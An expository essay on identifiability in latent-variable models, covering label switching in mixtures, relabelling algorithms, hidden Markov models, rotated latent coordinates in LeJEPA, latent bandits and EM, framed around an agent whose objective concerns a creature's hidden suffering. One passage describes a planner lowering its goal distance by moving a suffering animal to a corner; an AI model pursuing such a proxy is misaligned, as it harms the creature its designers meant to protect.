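In practice, the agent may not look indifferent. Statisticians usually approximate the posterior with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which generates a long sequence of parameter settings whose frequencies should match the posterior. The Gibbs sampler, a popular version for mixtures, alternates between two steps. It randomly assigns each observation to a state, using the probabilities under the current parameters, and then draws new parameters given those assignments. It would have to reassign most of the observations at once to switch from one numbering to another. According to *Computational Solutions for Bayesian Inference in Mixture Models* (Celeux, Kamary and colleagues, 2018), the probability of seeing a switch goes to zero as the sample grows.

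Jasra and colleagues tried this on 100 simulated readings from four well-separated normal distributions. In 150,000 iterations, the Gibbs sampler found the four means but visited only one of the 24 ways to number them. Another sampler, which periodically flattens the posterior so that it can move across it more easily, visited 22.

When a sampler stays in one numbering of the hidden categories, the objective arbitrarily favours one action instead of rating both equally. One run may favour treating the creature, while another run on the same data, from a different starting point, may favour leaving it untreated. EM has the same problem because it also settles on a single numbering. *Statistical inference for association studies in the presence of binary outcome misclassification* (2023) describes a similar problem in regression. When a predictor affects a hidden yes-or-no outcome, swapping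 the names of the outcomes reverses the sign of the effect, so a harmful exposure appears protective.

A run in which the labels switch partway is worse. If the low-reading state is labeled state 1 in a fraction f of the draws and the labels are reversed in the rest, the estimated utilities are those of a designer who gives probability f to the low-reading condition being the one without suffering. A designer could base that probability on evidence about the creature, but f depends on when the sampler happened to switch.

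Statisticians disagree about whether staying in one numbering is a fault in a sampler. The economist John Geweke has argued that it makes inference easier. Lee and colleagues reply that a sampler which misses most of the posterior's peaks has failed to converge, and that with many components, nobody can check whether it has stayed near one peak. Geweke's view is reasonable if the aim is to describe the groups in the data, because every numbering describes them equally well. But neither staying in one numbering nor visiting them all helps rank policies by labelled utilities. Celeux and colleagues describe how to make a sampler visit every numbering by randomly shuffling the labels after each step, but this brings back the probabilities of 1/K.

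### Relabelling, and what it leaves out

Relabelling algorithms renumber the states in each draw so that each number refers to the same state in every draw. Papastamoulis (2015) presents *label.switching*, a software package with eight such methods, including one by Stephens. For each draw, Stephens's method makes a table of the probability that each observation belongs to each state. It averages the tables over all the draws, then renumbers the states in each draw to bring its table as close as possible to the average in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It repeats these steps until there is no further improvement.

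Suppose that in three draws, a reading has probabilities 0.99, 0.98 and 0.01 of coming from state 1. The average is 0.66. Swapping the two states in the third draw changes its 0.01 to 0.99, so all three draws agree. Checking every numbering would be slow, since ten states have more than 3.6 million of them, but several of the methods avoid this by solving an equivalent assignment problem. On the crab data, Stephens's method turns probabilities near 1/2 into much more distinct ones.

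Swapping the state numbers in the same way in every draw also swaps them in the average table, so each draw is exactly as far from the average as before. The criterion therefore has at least K! equally good solutions, and which one the procedure returns depends on the initial numbering. Relabelling makes "state 1" refer to the same condition in every draw, but it can't ensure that this is the condition the designer had in mind, because the calculation uses no information about the designer's intention.

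Methods that compare each draw with a fixed reference have the same limitation, because the numbering of the reference draw is arbitrary. *Salient Bayesian Clustering for Proportional Data via a Multivariate Beta Mixture Model* (2026) uses one such method, *equivalence classes representatives*. It starts from one complete assignment of observations to states, typically from a draw with high posterior density, and renumbers every other draw to agree with this assignment on as many observations as possible.

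Relabelling also can't show that the sampler explored the posterior properly. *Folded Transport MCMC* puts the components in a fixed order before sampling, which removes the duplicate numberings, and computes a measure of convergence on what remains. In its test on a three-component mixture, relabelling after sampling recovered the correct estimates but gave no assurance of convergence.

Some quantities need no relabelling because they are the same however the groups are numbered. *Relabelling in Bayesian mixture models by pivotal units* (Egidi, Pappadà and colleagues, 2015) points out that these include predictions of new observations and the probability that two observations belong to the same group. Averages over all the groups don't depend on the labels either. *A Bayesian Framework for Latent Compliance Modeling in Cluster Randomized Trials* (2025) distinguishes the treatment effect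 averaged over the groups from the effect within each hidden group, which does depend on the labels. *An Overview of Mixture Models* (2008) notes that if renumbering the groups doesn't change a loss function, it also doesn't change the Bayesian estimate that minimizes the expected loss.

An objective can use these quantities directly. Suppose the sensor read −2 on Monday, and the agent's goal is for the creature to be in the same state on Friday as it was on Monday. Monday's state was the low-reading one with probability 0.9992. If treatment makes the share of that state 0.6 on Friday, independently of Monday's state, the probability of a match is

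0.9992 × 0.6 + 0.0008 × 0.4 ≈ 0.600,

compared with about 0.300 without treatment. Both numberings give these values. Whether Monday's state is worth returning to is something the designer has to know from elsewhere.

Egidi and colleagues also name groups after particular observations. Their algorithm looks for one observation per group such that no two ever share a group. This ties the labels to cases that someone could examine, although the algorithm picks the cases for how well they separate the groups, and nobody needs to know anything else about them.

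### Too many states, and states that split

Kruskal's theorem takes the number of classes as given. Suppose someone fits a three-state model to the creature, which has only two states. The extra state can have a share of zero, and then its mean reading can be anything, or it can duplicate a real state. For example, the high-reading state, which has a share of 0.7, can be split into two states with mean 2 whose shares add up to 0.7, such as 0.5 and 0.2. Either way the density of the readings is unchanged, so the model is no longer identifiable even up to renaming, as *Empirical Bayes in Bayesian learning* (2024) observes.

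Fitting too many states can break even an objective that avoids labels. "Keep the creature in the state with the highest average reading" is well defined for two states. But if a fit with three states splits the higher state into two copies, with estimated means of 2.01 and 1.99, the objective covers only the copy at 2.01. Its value may then be 0.5 or 0.2 instead of 0.7, depending on how the fit divided the 0.7 between the copies, and the agent will pursue a difference between them that is only sampling noise.

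The prior on the components' shares determines whether surplus components become empty or duplicate existing ones as the data grow. *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (2022) describes a theorem by Rousseau and Mengersen about the usual prior, the Dirichlet distribution, whose concentration α favours unequal shares when it is small. Under certain regularity conditions, surplus components become empty if α is below d/2 and become duplicates if it is above, where d is the number of parameters that describe each component. When only the mean of each state is unknown, d = 1 and the threshold is 0.5. A uniform prior on the shares has α = 1, so it leads to duplicates. Someone who picks it because it seems neutral therefore makes it likely that a state they care about will split. Estimating α from the data avoids this in large samples, since *Empirical Bayes in Bayesian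 learning* proves that the estimate tends to zero.

A model can also split a real state if it assumes the wrong distribution for the readings. Suppose the creature's low readings have a long tail of very low values. One normal distribution can't match this shape, so with enough data, two fit better. A utility attached to one of them then covers only part of the original condition, and a policy that merely shifts readings into the tail looks like a gain or a loss.

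*Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components* (2020) proves that if the assumed shape of the components is even slightly wrong, the posterior probability of any particular finite number of components tends to zero as the data grow. This happens because the model keeps adding components to improve the fit. *Mixture models with a prior on the number of components* (2015) gives electrical recordings of several neurons as a case where a true number exists, but says that even there the form of the components is usually far from clear.

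A split does no harm if all the pieces have the same utility. If states 1a and 1b are both worth u, they contribute u times their combined share, so it doesn't matter how the fit divides that share between them. *Without Pain* (2024) builds this idea into a model for categorical data. Each cluster consists of several latent classes, and swapping classes within a cluster leaves the cluster's overall distribution unchanged, so only the clusters need consistent names.

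Someone still has to decide which components belong together. Grün (2018) explains in *Model-based Clustering* that several components may form a single peak in the data, and what counts as a true cluster depends on the purpose of the analysis. A biologist might treat mild and severe distress as one condition, while a designer who cares about suffering might want to keep them separate.

Relabelling methods usually deal with a varying number of states by discarding draws. *Without Pain* keeps only the draws with the most common number of occupied clusters, and Egidi and colleagues drop draws in which two of their reference observations fall into the same group. This gives a clear description of the groups, but an agent that plans with the remaining draws has ruled out the possibility that the state it values isn't a separate state.

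### What the order of observations adds

So far the checks have been independent, but a creature often stays in the same state from one check to the next. A hidden Markov model represents this by letting the probability of each latent state depend on the previous state, while each observation depends only on the current state. Given the state at a particular moment, the observations before, at and after that moment form three groups that are independent of one another, so they can serve as Kruskal's three sensors.

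Using this, Allman and colleagues prove that a hidden Markov model with r states and κ possible readings is generically identifiable up to renaming from 2k + 1 consecutive observations if

C(k + κ − 1, κ − 1) ≥ r,

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m things from n. Two states and a binary alarm need only three consecutive checks. Six states need eleven checks with a binary alarm, but only five if the sensor has three possible readings.

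To see how one alarm can be enough, suppose the creature is in the high-alarm state on 20% of checks. The alarm rate is 0.9 in that state and 0.4 in the other. If the creature is in the high-alarm state at one check, it is still there at the next with probability 0.84. For the other state, that probability is 0.96. An observer who knows none of these numbers can measure the overall alarm rate, 0.5, and the covariance between readings, which is 0.032 one check apart and 0.0256 two checks apart. The ratio of the covariances, 0.8, measures how persistent the states are.

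Let π be the share of state 1, and let d be its alarm rate minus that of state 2. Then π(1 − π)d² = 0.032²/0.0256 = 0.04. The observer can also multiply the deviations of three consecutive readings from 0.5. The average product is 0.00768, which equals 0.8² × 0.04 × d(1 − 2π), so d(1 − 2π) = 0.3. It follows that

d² = 0.3² + 4 × 0.04 = 0.25,

and d is either 0.5 or −0.5. If it is 0.5, state 1 has a share of 0.2 and an alarm rate of 0.9. If it is −0.5, state 1 has a share of 0.8 and an alarm rate of 0.4. These are the same model with the states numbered differently, and further data can't determine the sign.

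The method depends on the states being persistent. If each state were independent of the previous one, both covariances would be zero, and the order of the checks would add no information. Checking too rarely has a similar effect. Using only every tenth check reduces the covariance between successive readings from 0.032 to about 0.004, which takes far more data to measure.

Observing the system over time doesn't break the symmetry between labels either. *Multi-Target Tracking of Cooperating Swarms by an Ensemble Gaussian Mixture Filter* (2026), which tracks several moving groups at once, proves that renumbering the groups leaves the posterior unchanged at every time step, because neither the starting distribution nor the rules of motion and detection depend on the labels. The filter therefore runs a version of Stephens's algorithm at each step.

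The order does provide more ways to describe a state without naming it. In the example, the creature's spells in the high-alarm state last 6.25 checks on average, and its spells in the other state last 25. "The state with the shorter spells" therefore refers to the same condition under either numbering, and someone who knows that the creature suffers in short bouts could use that description to write the objective.

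## When hidden coordinates can be rotated or distorted

Many hidden quantities vary continuously, such as a creature's pain or body temperature. A model can represent such a latent state as a list of numbers, called coordinates, and a designer may want to attach a penalty to one of them. Renaming K categories gives only K! equivalent versions of a model, but coordinates can change in infinitely many ways without affecting the model's predictions. The mildest changes rotate the space of states, and the worst bend it so much that neighbouring states end up far apart.

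### Choosing coordinates in a linear model

The linear-Gaussian state-space model is the simplest case. At time t the latent state is a vector z_t, the agent takes action a_t, and

z_{t+1} = Az_t + Ba_t + w_t,  x_t = Cz_t + v_t,

where x_t is the observation, A, B and C are fixed matrices, and w_t and v_t are Gaussian noise. Now take any invertible matrix T and use Tz as the latent state instead of z. If A becomes TAT⁻¹, B becomes TB, C becomes CT⁻¹ and the noise w_t becomes Tw_t, the predictions stay the same, because CT⁻¹ times Tz is just Cz. Engineers call this a similarity transformation. The two versions are observationally equivalent under every policy, so no experiment can favour one of them.

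Control engineers often use a quadratic cost zᵀQz, where the matrix Q holds the weights. If Q stays fixed while the coordinates change, the objective changes. Even a change of units can change the best action. Suppose z is a single number, the action a makes the average next state z + a, and the cost is the square of the next state plus a². Starting from z = 1, the best action is −0.5. If the model stores the state in units ten times smaller, the same formula gives the state a hundred times more weight, and the best action is about −0.99. Preserving the original objective means replacing Q with (T⁻¹)ᵀQT⁻¹, which requires knowing T, the map from the old coordinates to the new ones. A cost on the observations, such as xᵀx, needs no adjustment.

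Requiring the coordinates to be uncorrelated, with variance 1, settles their units. If z meets this requirement, Tz has covariance TTᵀ, so Tz also meets it only if TTᵀ is the identity matrix, which means T is orthogonal (a rotation or reflection). *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) explains why Gaussian data can't remove the remaining ambiguity. The density of a standard Gaussian vector depends only on its length, which rotations and reflections preserve. Factor analysis, a method that explains many correlated measurements by a few hidden factors, has had this problem for decades.

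Suppose z₁ is a creature's body temperature and z₂ its blood sugar, each measured relative to its average. The designer sets the cost to the square of the model's first coordinate. If the fitted model has rotated the space a quarter turn, its first coordinate is −z₂, so the cost penalizes unusual blood sugar. After an eighth of a turn, the first coordinate is (z₁ − z₂)/√2, a blend of the two. The table gives the costs of three policies that bring the creature to different states (z₁, z₂).

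| Cost | Policy A: (0, 2) | Policy B: (1, 1) | Policy C: (2, 0) | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate squared, no rotation | 0 | 1 | 4 | A |
| First coordinate squared, quarter turn | 4 | 1 | 0 | C |
| First coordinate squared, eighth of a turn | 2 | 0 | 2 | B |
| Squared distance from the origin, any rotation | 4 | 2 | 4 | B |

Each rotation makes a different policy best, although all three versions of the model predict the same observations. Rotations do not change the squared distance from the origin, and its multiples are the only quadratic costs that every rotation leaves unchanged. A rotation can turn any direction into any other, so such a cost must weight all directions equally.

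If a cost function on a single state is unchanged by every rotation and reflection, it can depend only on the state's distance from the origin, which is the average state. This may be acceptable for temperature and blood sugar, which should stay near normal, but it doesn't work for pain. A half turn exchanges a state with less pain than average for one with more pain than average by the same amount, so the function must assign both the same cost.

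### Bending the hidden space

In a linear model, each observation is a weighted sum of the latent coordinates plus noise. Camera images depend on object positions in a more complicated way, so world models usually use neural networks. Hyvarinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that if the function from latent states to observations is unrestricted, infinitely many sets of independent latent coordinates always explain the same data.

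*The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) reviews a proof that builds the coordinates one at a time. Suppose the observations are a creature's heart rate and how much it moves. Let the first latent coordinate be the percentile of its heart rate, and the second the percentile of its movement among moments with the same heart rate. These coordinates are independent and uniformly distributed, and together they determine both observations exactly. A second model could just as well start with the percentile of movement, then take the percentile of heart rate among moments with the same movement. Keeping the second coordinate low means keeping the creature unusually still for its heart rate in the first model, but keeping its heart unusually slow for its movement in the second.

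The latent coordinates of every nonlinear model can also be rotated. As Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025) explain in *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, one can transform the coordinates into independent standard Gaussian variables, rotate these, and then undo the first transformation. The new coordinates have exactly the same distribution as the old ones, and they fit the data equally well if the function that produces the observations changes to match. For example, suppose two independent latent coordinates are uniform between 0 and 1, and a state has the value 0.9 on both. The corresponding Gaussian values are (1.28, 1.28). Rotating them by 45 degrees gives (0, 1.81), and transforming back gives (0.5, 0.965), so the state moves from near the top of the first coordinate's range to the middle.

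The angle of rotation can vary from state to state. Take two standard Gaussian coordinates and rotate each state by half a turn for every unit of its distance from the origin. The state (1, 0) moves to (−1, 0), while (2, 0) makes a full turn and ends where it started, so the distance between them grows from 1 to 3. The overall distribution is still standard Gaussian, because all the states at a given distance rotate together. If we also adjust the rule for how states change, the distorted model is equivalent to the original under every policy.

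If all such distortions are allowed, a formula in the coordinates of a single state keeps its meaning only if it gives every state the same value. Someone who wants to use latent coordinates therefore has to assume something about the world that rules out most of the distortions.

### Recovering the state up to a rotation

Assumptions about how states change over time can do this. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, David Klindt, Yann LeCun and Randall Balestriero analyse LeJEPA, a method for training an encoder, a neural network that turns observations into vectors. It trains on pairs of related observations, such as two frames of a video. Training pulls the two vectors in each pair together, while a penalty keeps the overall distribution of vectors close to a standard Gaussian. Without the penalty, the encoder could make every pair match by giving all observations the same vector.

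The theory assumes that the latent coordinates are independent and change independently, that they have the same distribution at both moments, and that each new value is a function of the old one plus independent noise. For the main theorem, the latent state must also be standard Gaussian, and every coordinate must follow

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η,

where z′ is the new value, η is standard Gaussian noise, and ρ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how persistent the state is. The theorem says that an encoder whose outputs are standard Gaussian reaches the lowest possible loss if and only if its output is Uz for some orthogonal matrix U.

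The proof splits each output of the encoder into a linear function of the latent state, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. If these account for shares w₁, w₂, w₃, … of the output's variance, the correlation between its values at the two moments is

w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + …

Since ρ² is less than ρ, any nonlinear part lowers the correlation. With ρ = 0.9, a purely linear output gives a correlation of 0.9, and one that is half linear and half quadratic gives 0.855. The best encoder is therefore linear, and a linear map that keeps the coordinates uncorrelated with variance 1 is orthogonal. This excludes the distance-dependent rotation, which preserves the Gaussian distribution but lowers the correlation. Klindt and colleagues scrambled the observations with this distortion in one experiment, and the trained encoder undid it up to an ordinary rotation.

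They also prove that, among worlds that satisfy the three general assumptions, only Gaussian ones guarantee that the best encoder with uncorrelated, unit-variance outputs is linear. For other distributions, the most persistent feature of a coordinate is still an increasing or decreasing function of it, so it keeps or reverses the order of the values but does not preserve their spacing. When outcomes are uncertain, the spacing can affect which policy has the lower average. Suppose a learned coordinate gives pain levels of 0, 1 and 2 the values 0, 1 and 1.5. One policy always leads to a pain level of 1, and another leads to 2 with probability 0.6 and to 0 otherwise. Average pain is lower under the first policy (1 against 1.2), but the average learned value is lower under the second (0.9 against 1).

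The Gaussian distribution has the opposite role in linear models, where independent component analysis can separate independent factors only because they are non-Gaussian. The results are compatible because they concern different ambiguities. Non-Gaussian factors allow the linear method to remove the rotation, which LeJEPA leaves in place. (A sparsity condition can remove it in nonlinear models too, according to *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022).)

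Real training never reaches the exact optimum, so Klindt and colleagues also bound the error. Let δ be the amount by which the loss exceeds its minimum, let ε measure how far the covariance of the outputs is from the identity, and let D = δ/(2ρ(1 − ρ)). Then for some orthogonal U, the mean squared distance between the encoder's output and Uz is at most

D + (ε + D)².

With two coordinates and ρ = 0.95, the minimum loss is 0.2. If training ends with a loss 5% above this minimum, δ is 0.01 and D is about 0.105. With ε = 0.05, the bound is about 0.13, compared with a total variance of 2. The bound applies to the average error over the training distribution, so the error could be much larger in rare states that a planner might seek out.

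The assumption that all coordinates are equally persistent is especially problematic for values, because when it fails, an encoder can omit a coordinate that the values depend on. Suppose a creature's weight has ρ = 0.95 and its pain, which changes faster, has ρ = 0.85. A quadratic function of weight has a correlation of 0.95² ≈ 0.90 between the two moments, which is higher than pain's 0.85. An encoder with two outputs will then represent weight twice, once directly and once through the quadratic function, and leave pain out. Klindt and colleagues observed this kind of substitution when they gave the coordinates different persistence. Too few outputs cause a similar problem. With eight latent coordinates and fewer outputs, the encoder kept as many dimensions as its outputs allowed and lost the rest. It is still an open question what determines which dimensions it keeps.

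### From simulated states to a robot arm

When the assumptions hold, the method works well even in high dimensions. Klindt and colleagues measured R², the share of variance in the true coordinates explained by a linear function of the learned coordinates. R² stayed above 0.999 for up to 2,048 latent coordinates. It fell to 0.66 with 4,096 because each training step used only 256 examples, too few to estimate the covariance of so many outputs. Using 1,024 examples per step restored it to 0.9994.

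The harder test used Reacher, a simulated robot arm with a shoulder joint and a wrist joint. The two joint angles were the latent state, and the encoder saw only 64-by-64-pixel images. When the researchers drew the angles from a Gaussian distribution and changed them according to the theory, R² rose from 0.67 at ρ = 0.3 to 0.95 at ρ = 0.99.

They then used recordings of the arm moving under a controller trained to reach targets. The joint angles never explained more than about half of the variance in the learned coordinates, however far apart the paired frames were. With consecutive frames, a linear function of the learned coordinates explained 71% of the variance in the shoulder angle and none of the variance in the wrist angle. With frames eight apart, it explained 80% and 78%. The controller kept the wrist mostly near two positions, so its angle was far from Gaussian, and the joint angles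 also differed in how strongly they persisted over time. Because the recordings violated several assumptions at once, the experiment can't show how much each violation contributed.

Klindt and colleagues recommend collecting data through exploration that resembles a random walk in all directions. That is fine for a robot arm, but nobody who cares about a creature's suffering should vary that suffering at random to get better coordinates. The available records will mostly come from keepers who were trying to prevent suffering, and the guarantee failed for the arm when the data were goal-directed in this way.

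### Costs and goals that survive a rotation

Recovering the state up to a rotation is enough for planning only if the objective doesn't depend on the rotation. Klindt and colleagues prove that if no rotation or reflection of the state changes the cost, a planner using the learned coordinates chooses the same actions, at the same expected cost, as one using the true coordinates. They also assume that the planner has the correct transition probabilities in the learned coordinates.

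In a linear system with cost zᵀQz, the planner will also choose the right actions if Q changes to UQUᵀ along with the coordinates. The paper also counts a quadratic cost as safe when an engineer writes its weights directly in the learned coordinates. This is true in the limited sense that the planner solves a real control problem, with weights UᵀQU in the true coordinates, but that problem depends on U. Two training runs on the same data could produce different U, so the same weights could give one planner that protects body temperature and another that protects blood sugar.

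A goal given as an observation avoids this difficulty. Suppose the designer supplies a photograph of the creature in the desired condition, and the same encoder processes the photograph and the current camera image. If the true states are z* and z, the encoder turns them into Uz* and Uz, and the distance between these is

‖Uz − Uz*‖ = ‖z − z*‖.

The rotation affects the goal and the current state equally, so it cancels. If a designer instead writes the goal as coordinates, such as "reach (1, 0)", those coordinates refer to a different state after each rotation.

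Klindt and colleagues tried a simple version on the robot arm. They encoded 30 pairs of start and goal images, drew a straight line between each pair of vectors, and found the stored images closest to points along the line. When the encoder was trained on Gaussian data, the arm's resulting paths were about as direct as those planned from the true joint angles. The paths were longer when it was trained on the controller's recordings.

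The cancellation depends on U preserving distances. Suppose one policy misses the goal by 1 in the first coordinate and another misses it by 1.5 in the second. If the model stretches the first coordinate by a factor of 2, the misses become 2 and 1.5, and the ranking reverses. Whether a policy reaches the goal exactly is the only thing preserved under every invertible change of coordinates, because states that are equal in one coordinate system are equal in all of them.

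A photograph also specifies more than most designers want. If it shows a comfortable animal lying in the left corner of its pen at noon, the distance to the goal depends on the animal's comfort, its position and the lighting. Since the model standardizes every coordinate, a typical change in lighting counts as much as a typical change in pain. A planner could therefore reduce the distance by moving a suffering animal to the left corner.

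### Actions that the data rarely contain

A planner must also predict the effects of actions. For a system whose average next state is Az + Ba, Zhang and colleagues define two margins that must both be positive for their guarantee to hold. The first concerns whether the encoder finds the right coordinates. Let R be the covariance matrix of Az + Ba under the policy that produced the data. Its eigenvalues show how much of the variance in each latent direction one can predict a step ahead. The margin is

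λ_min(R) − λ_max(R)²,

the smallest eigenvalue minus the square of the largest. If the eigenvalues are 0.6 and 0.5, the margin is 0.5 − 0.36 = 0.14. If they are 0.6 and 0.3, it is −0.06, and a nonlinear function of the first direction could be easier to predict than the second direction itself. It might then take the second direction's place, as the quadratic function of weight did with pain.

A negative margin doesn't necessarily ruin recovery of the coordinates. Zhang and colleagues kept one eigenvalue at 0.6 and varied the other from 0.1 to 0.6, and the margin changed sign at 0.36. The errors fell smoothly as the second eigenvalue rose, with no sudden change there. A positive margin is sufficient for recovering the coordinates, but it may not be necessary.

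The other margin is the variance of the actions in the least varied direction, once the state is known. In the experiments, the policy was

a = √(1 − σ²) Kz + ση,

where K is a fixed matrix, η is standard Gaussian noise, and σ sets the amount of exploration. The margin is then σ². The overall variance of the actions is the same for every σ, so a simple summary of the data wouldn't reveal that they contain little exploration. When σ = 0, the data determine only the combined matrix A + BK, as with the keeper whose dose always equalled the state.

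When σ is small but positive, errors in the keeper example can be amplified by a factor of up to 1/σ². The theory shows only that some models have such errors, but models trained with little exploration in the experiments also predicted the recorded actions well and other actions badly.

This affected planning even though the goals were observations. The planner encoded the current observation and the goal, compared 210 sequences of six actions, and chose the one whose predicted endpoint was closest to the goal. This did not require identifying the rotation. When the training data included little exploration, the chosen sequences often ended far from where the model predicted, but with enough exploration the average error over 180 reachable goals almost disappeared. A well-defined objective can still lead to bad choices if the model is wrong about untried actions. Planning may make this worse,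 because a planner picks the action with the best predicted outcome, and an untried action may have the best prediction only because of an error in the model.

### Equally good models that recommend different treatments

Doctors face a version of this problem when the best treatment for a patient depends on something they can't measure. In a bandit problem, a decision-maker repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown average rewards. In a latent bandit problem, those averages depend on a hidden state, which earlier cases can help to infer. In *Identifiable Latent Bandits*, Balcıoğlu, Mwai and colleagues (2024) point out that several latent-variable models may fit earlier patients' records equally well but infer different hidden states for a new patient. The decision-maker may then recommend a worse treatment because of the model it happened to use.

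They give conditions under which this can't happen. Each patient has a constant latent state z, and each set of measurements is an invertible function of z plus Gaussian noise. A neural network learns to tell which patient each set of measurements came from. If the patients differ enough, with unlimited data the network recovers their states up to an affine transformation, z = Mẑ + b, where ẑ is the learned state, M is an invertible matrix and b is a fixed vector.

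This ambiguity is larger than a rotation because M can stretch the space as well as turn it. But the ranking of treatments stays the same if rewards are linear in z and are estimated afresh in the learned coordinates. Since z = Mẑ + b, treatment k's average reward θₖᵀz equals (θₖᵀM)ẑ + θₖᵀb. A regression of recorded rewards on ẑ can estimate both terms if it includes a separate constant for each treatment.

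For example, suppose drug 1 has reward z₁ and drug 2 has reward z₂, and a patient's state is (2, 1), so drug 1 is better. A model rotated by a quarter turn gives the patient's state as (−1, 2). Someone who keeps the old formulas will calculate rewards of −1 and 2 and prescribe drug 2. Regressing reward on the new coordinates gives the second coordinate as drug 1's reward and minus the first as drug 2's, so the calculated rewards are 2 and 1 again.

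The method needs recorded rewards. Here they come from patients' responses to treatment, which doctors eventually observe, so the latent state is used only to predict those responses. If the objective is the latent state itself, as when nobody ever measures the creature's pain, the regression has no recorded rewards to fit.

In simulations, Balcıoğlu and colleagues found that their identifiable model had a larger advantage when the task was harder. They compared it with a variational autoencoder, a common latent-variable model that doesn't guarantee identifiability. When a two-layer network produced the measurements, the identifiable model picked the best action 84% of the time and the autoencoder 82%. With four layers, they scored 80% and 48%, even though their learned states had fairly similar average correlations with the true states (0.90 and 0.85). A high correlation with the true state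 is therefore weak evidence that a model will lead to good decisions.

### How realistic the assumptions are

We cannot tell from the distribution of observations alone whether the real latent states are Gaussian, because a change of coordinates can make almost any continuous state Gaussian. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the quantities relevant to a task are often sums of many small influences, and such sums tend towards a Gaussian distribution. This is plausible for body temperature, but less so for pain if an animal is usually free of pain and has occasional severe episodes.

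The assumptions about change are easier to test. At the optimum, each learned coordinate should be equally persistent, and the noise should have the same variance in every state. If a trained encoder's outputs behave differently, either the training fell short or the world doesn't fit the theory. Nobody knows the true coordinates for natural photographs, so Klindt and colleagues checked whether a linear function of the learned coordinates could detect nine properties that people had annotated. The average accuracy was 0.677, compared with 0.5 for guessing. This was better than the other encoders they tested, but far from the near-perfect recovery in simulations.

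Invertibility is the more troubling assumption for anyone who cares about hidden states, because it requires every observation to contain the full state, however scrambled. Two animals in different amounts of pain must then always produce different sensor readings. The theory applies when a designer has all the relevant information but doesn't know how to interpret it, whereas suffering is often hard to infer because the information is missing.

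Balcıoğlu and colleagues hid part of the state by adding more and more noise to the measurements. A method that inferred the state from measurements alone kept choosing suboptimal treatments, while one that also used the rewards and sometimes explored was better able to correct itself. In a simulator of Alzheimer's disease, an ordinary bandit algorithm that ignored the latent state became preferable once that state was noisy enough. These remedies again rely on observed rewards.

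If an animal in pain can look exactly like a comfortable one, an encoder gives both the same vector, and knowing the rotation wouldn't separate them. Using several minutes of video instead of a single frame may restore invertibility if the pain eventually shows in how the animal moves. If the pain never affects anything a sensor can detect, an objective about it is unlearnable in the same way as the wish to have one's name on the departed spacecraft.

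## What the fitting procedure chooses

When several models fit the data equally well, a fitting procedure still returns only one, and a utility attached to that model's states depends on which one. The usual procedure for mixture models is expectation-maximization (EM), which improves a starting guess step by step. That guess can determine which state gets which name.

### What EM guarantees

*Maximum Likelihood from Incomplete Data via the EM Algorithm* (Dempster, Laird and Rubin, 1977) gave EM its name and general form. In one of its examples, 197 animals fall into four categories, with counts of 125, 18, 20 and 34. A genetic model gives the categories probabilities of ½ + π/4, (1 − π)/4, (1 − π)/4 and π/4, where π is unknown. Estimating π would be easy if the 125 animals in the first category could be divided into two groups, with probabilities ½ and π/4, but nobody observes which animals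 belong to which group.

EM starts with a guess, say π = 0.5. The expectation step, or E-step, estimates that about 25 of the 125 animals belong to the second part. The maximization step, or M-step, treats that estimate as an observed count and re-estimates π as (25 + 34)/(25 + 34 + 18 + 20) ≈ 0.608. Repeating the two steps gives 0.624 and then 0.626, and the estimates settle at 0.6268.

The likelihood never falls during this process. Let L(θ) be the log-likelihood of parameters θ. Let Q(θ′ | θ) be the log-probability that new parameters θ′ give to the data and the latent states together, averaged over the latent states as the current parameters θ infer them. Then

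L(θ′) − L(θ) = [Q(θ′ | θ) − Q(θ | θ)] + D(θ, θ′),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the latent states inferred under θ and under θ′. The M-step chooses the θ′ that maximizes Q, so the bracket can't be negative, and neither can D.

By the same equation, the M-step maximizes L(θ′) − D(θ, θ′), the log-likelihood minus a penalty for changing the states inferred from the data. Swapping the names of two well-separated states would change the inferred state for nearly every reading, so EM tends to keep whatever naming it has begun to develop.

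Dempster and colleagues acknowledge that none of this guarantees that EM finds the global maximum of the likelihood. *On the Convergence Properties of the EM Algorithm* (Wu, 1983) gives conditions under which the estimates can only approach stationary points, where the likelihood has zero slope in every direction. A stationary point may be the global maximum, a lower local maximum or a saddle point. If the likelihood has a single peak and meets a smoothness condition, EM always finds that peak. The likelihood in the animal example has one peak, so every starting guess strictly between 0 and 1 leads to 0.6268. The likelihood of a mixture with K distinct states has at least K! peaks, one for each way of naming the states.

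The parameters may also keep moving after the likelihood has levelled off. Noll (2026), in *Convergence of the EM algorithm via proximal techniques*, points out that they can cycle or drift to infinity. The penalty D restrains only changes that affect the inferred latent states, so parameters can still move in other directions. Anyone who ranks policies with a fitted model should therefore check that both the likelihood and the policies' values have settled.

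### How the starting guess names the states

Suppose the creature is in each of its two states half the time, and readings have variance 1 in both. The model gives state 1 a mean reading of m and state 2 a mean reading of −m, and only m is unknown. The true means are 2 and −2, so m = 2 and m = −2 both describe the creature correctly.

Under the current estimate m, a reading x comes from state 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2mx)). With m = 0.1, for example, a reading of 2 has probability 0.60 of coming from state 1. The M-step then averages the readings, counting each one as x to the extent that it seems to come from state 1 and as −x to the extent that it seems to come from state 2. With unlimited data, this makes the new estimate

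E[x tanh(mx)],

the formula that Daskalakis, Tzamos and Zampetakis (2016), in *Ten Steps of EM Suffice for Mixtures of Two Gaussians*, analyse. Three starting guesses give the following estimates.

| Step | Start at 0.1 | Start at −0.1 | Start at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.49 | −0.49 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.59 | −1.59 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.99 | −1.99 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.00 | −2.00 | 0 |

When mx is small, tanh(mx) is close to mx, so each step multiplies m by about 5, the average of x². Even a starting value of one millionth grows at this rate and keeps its sign. If m starts at exactly 0, the two states are identical, every reading is equally likely to come from either, and EM never separates them. This can happen in practice if someone gives both states the same starting parameters.

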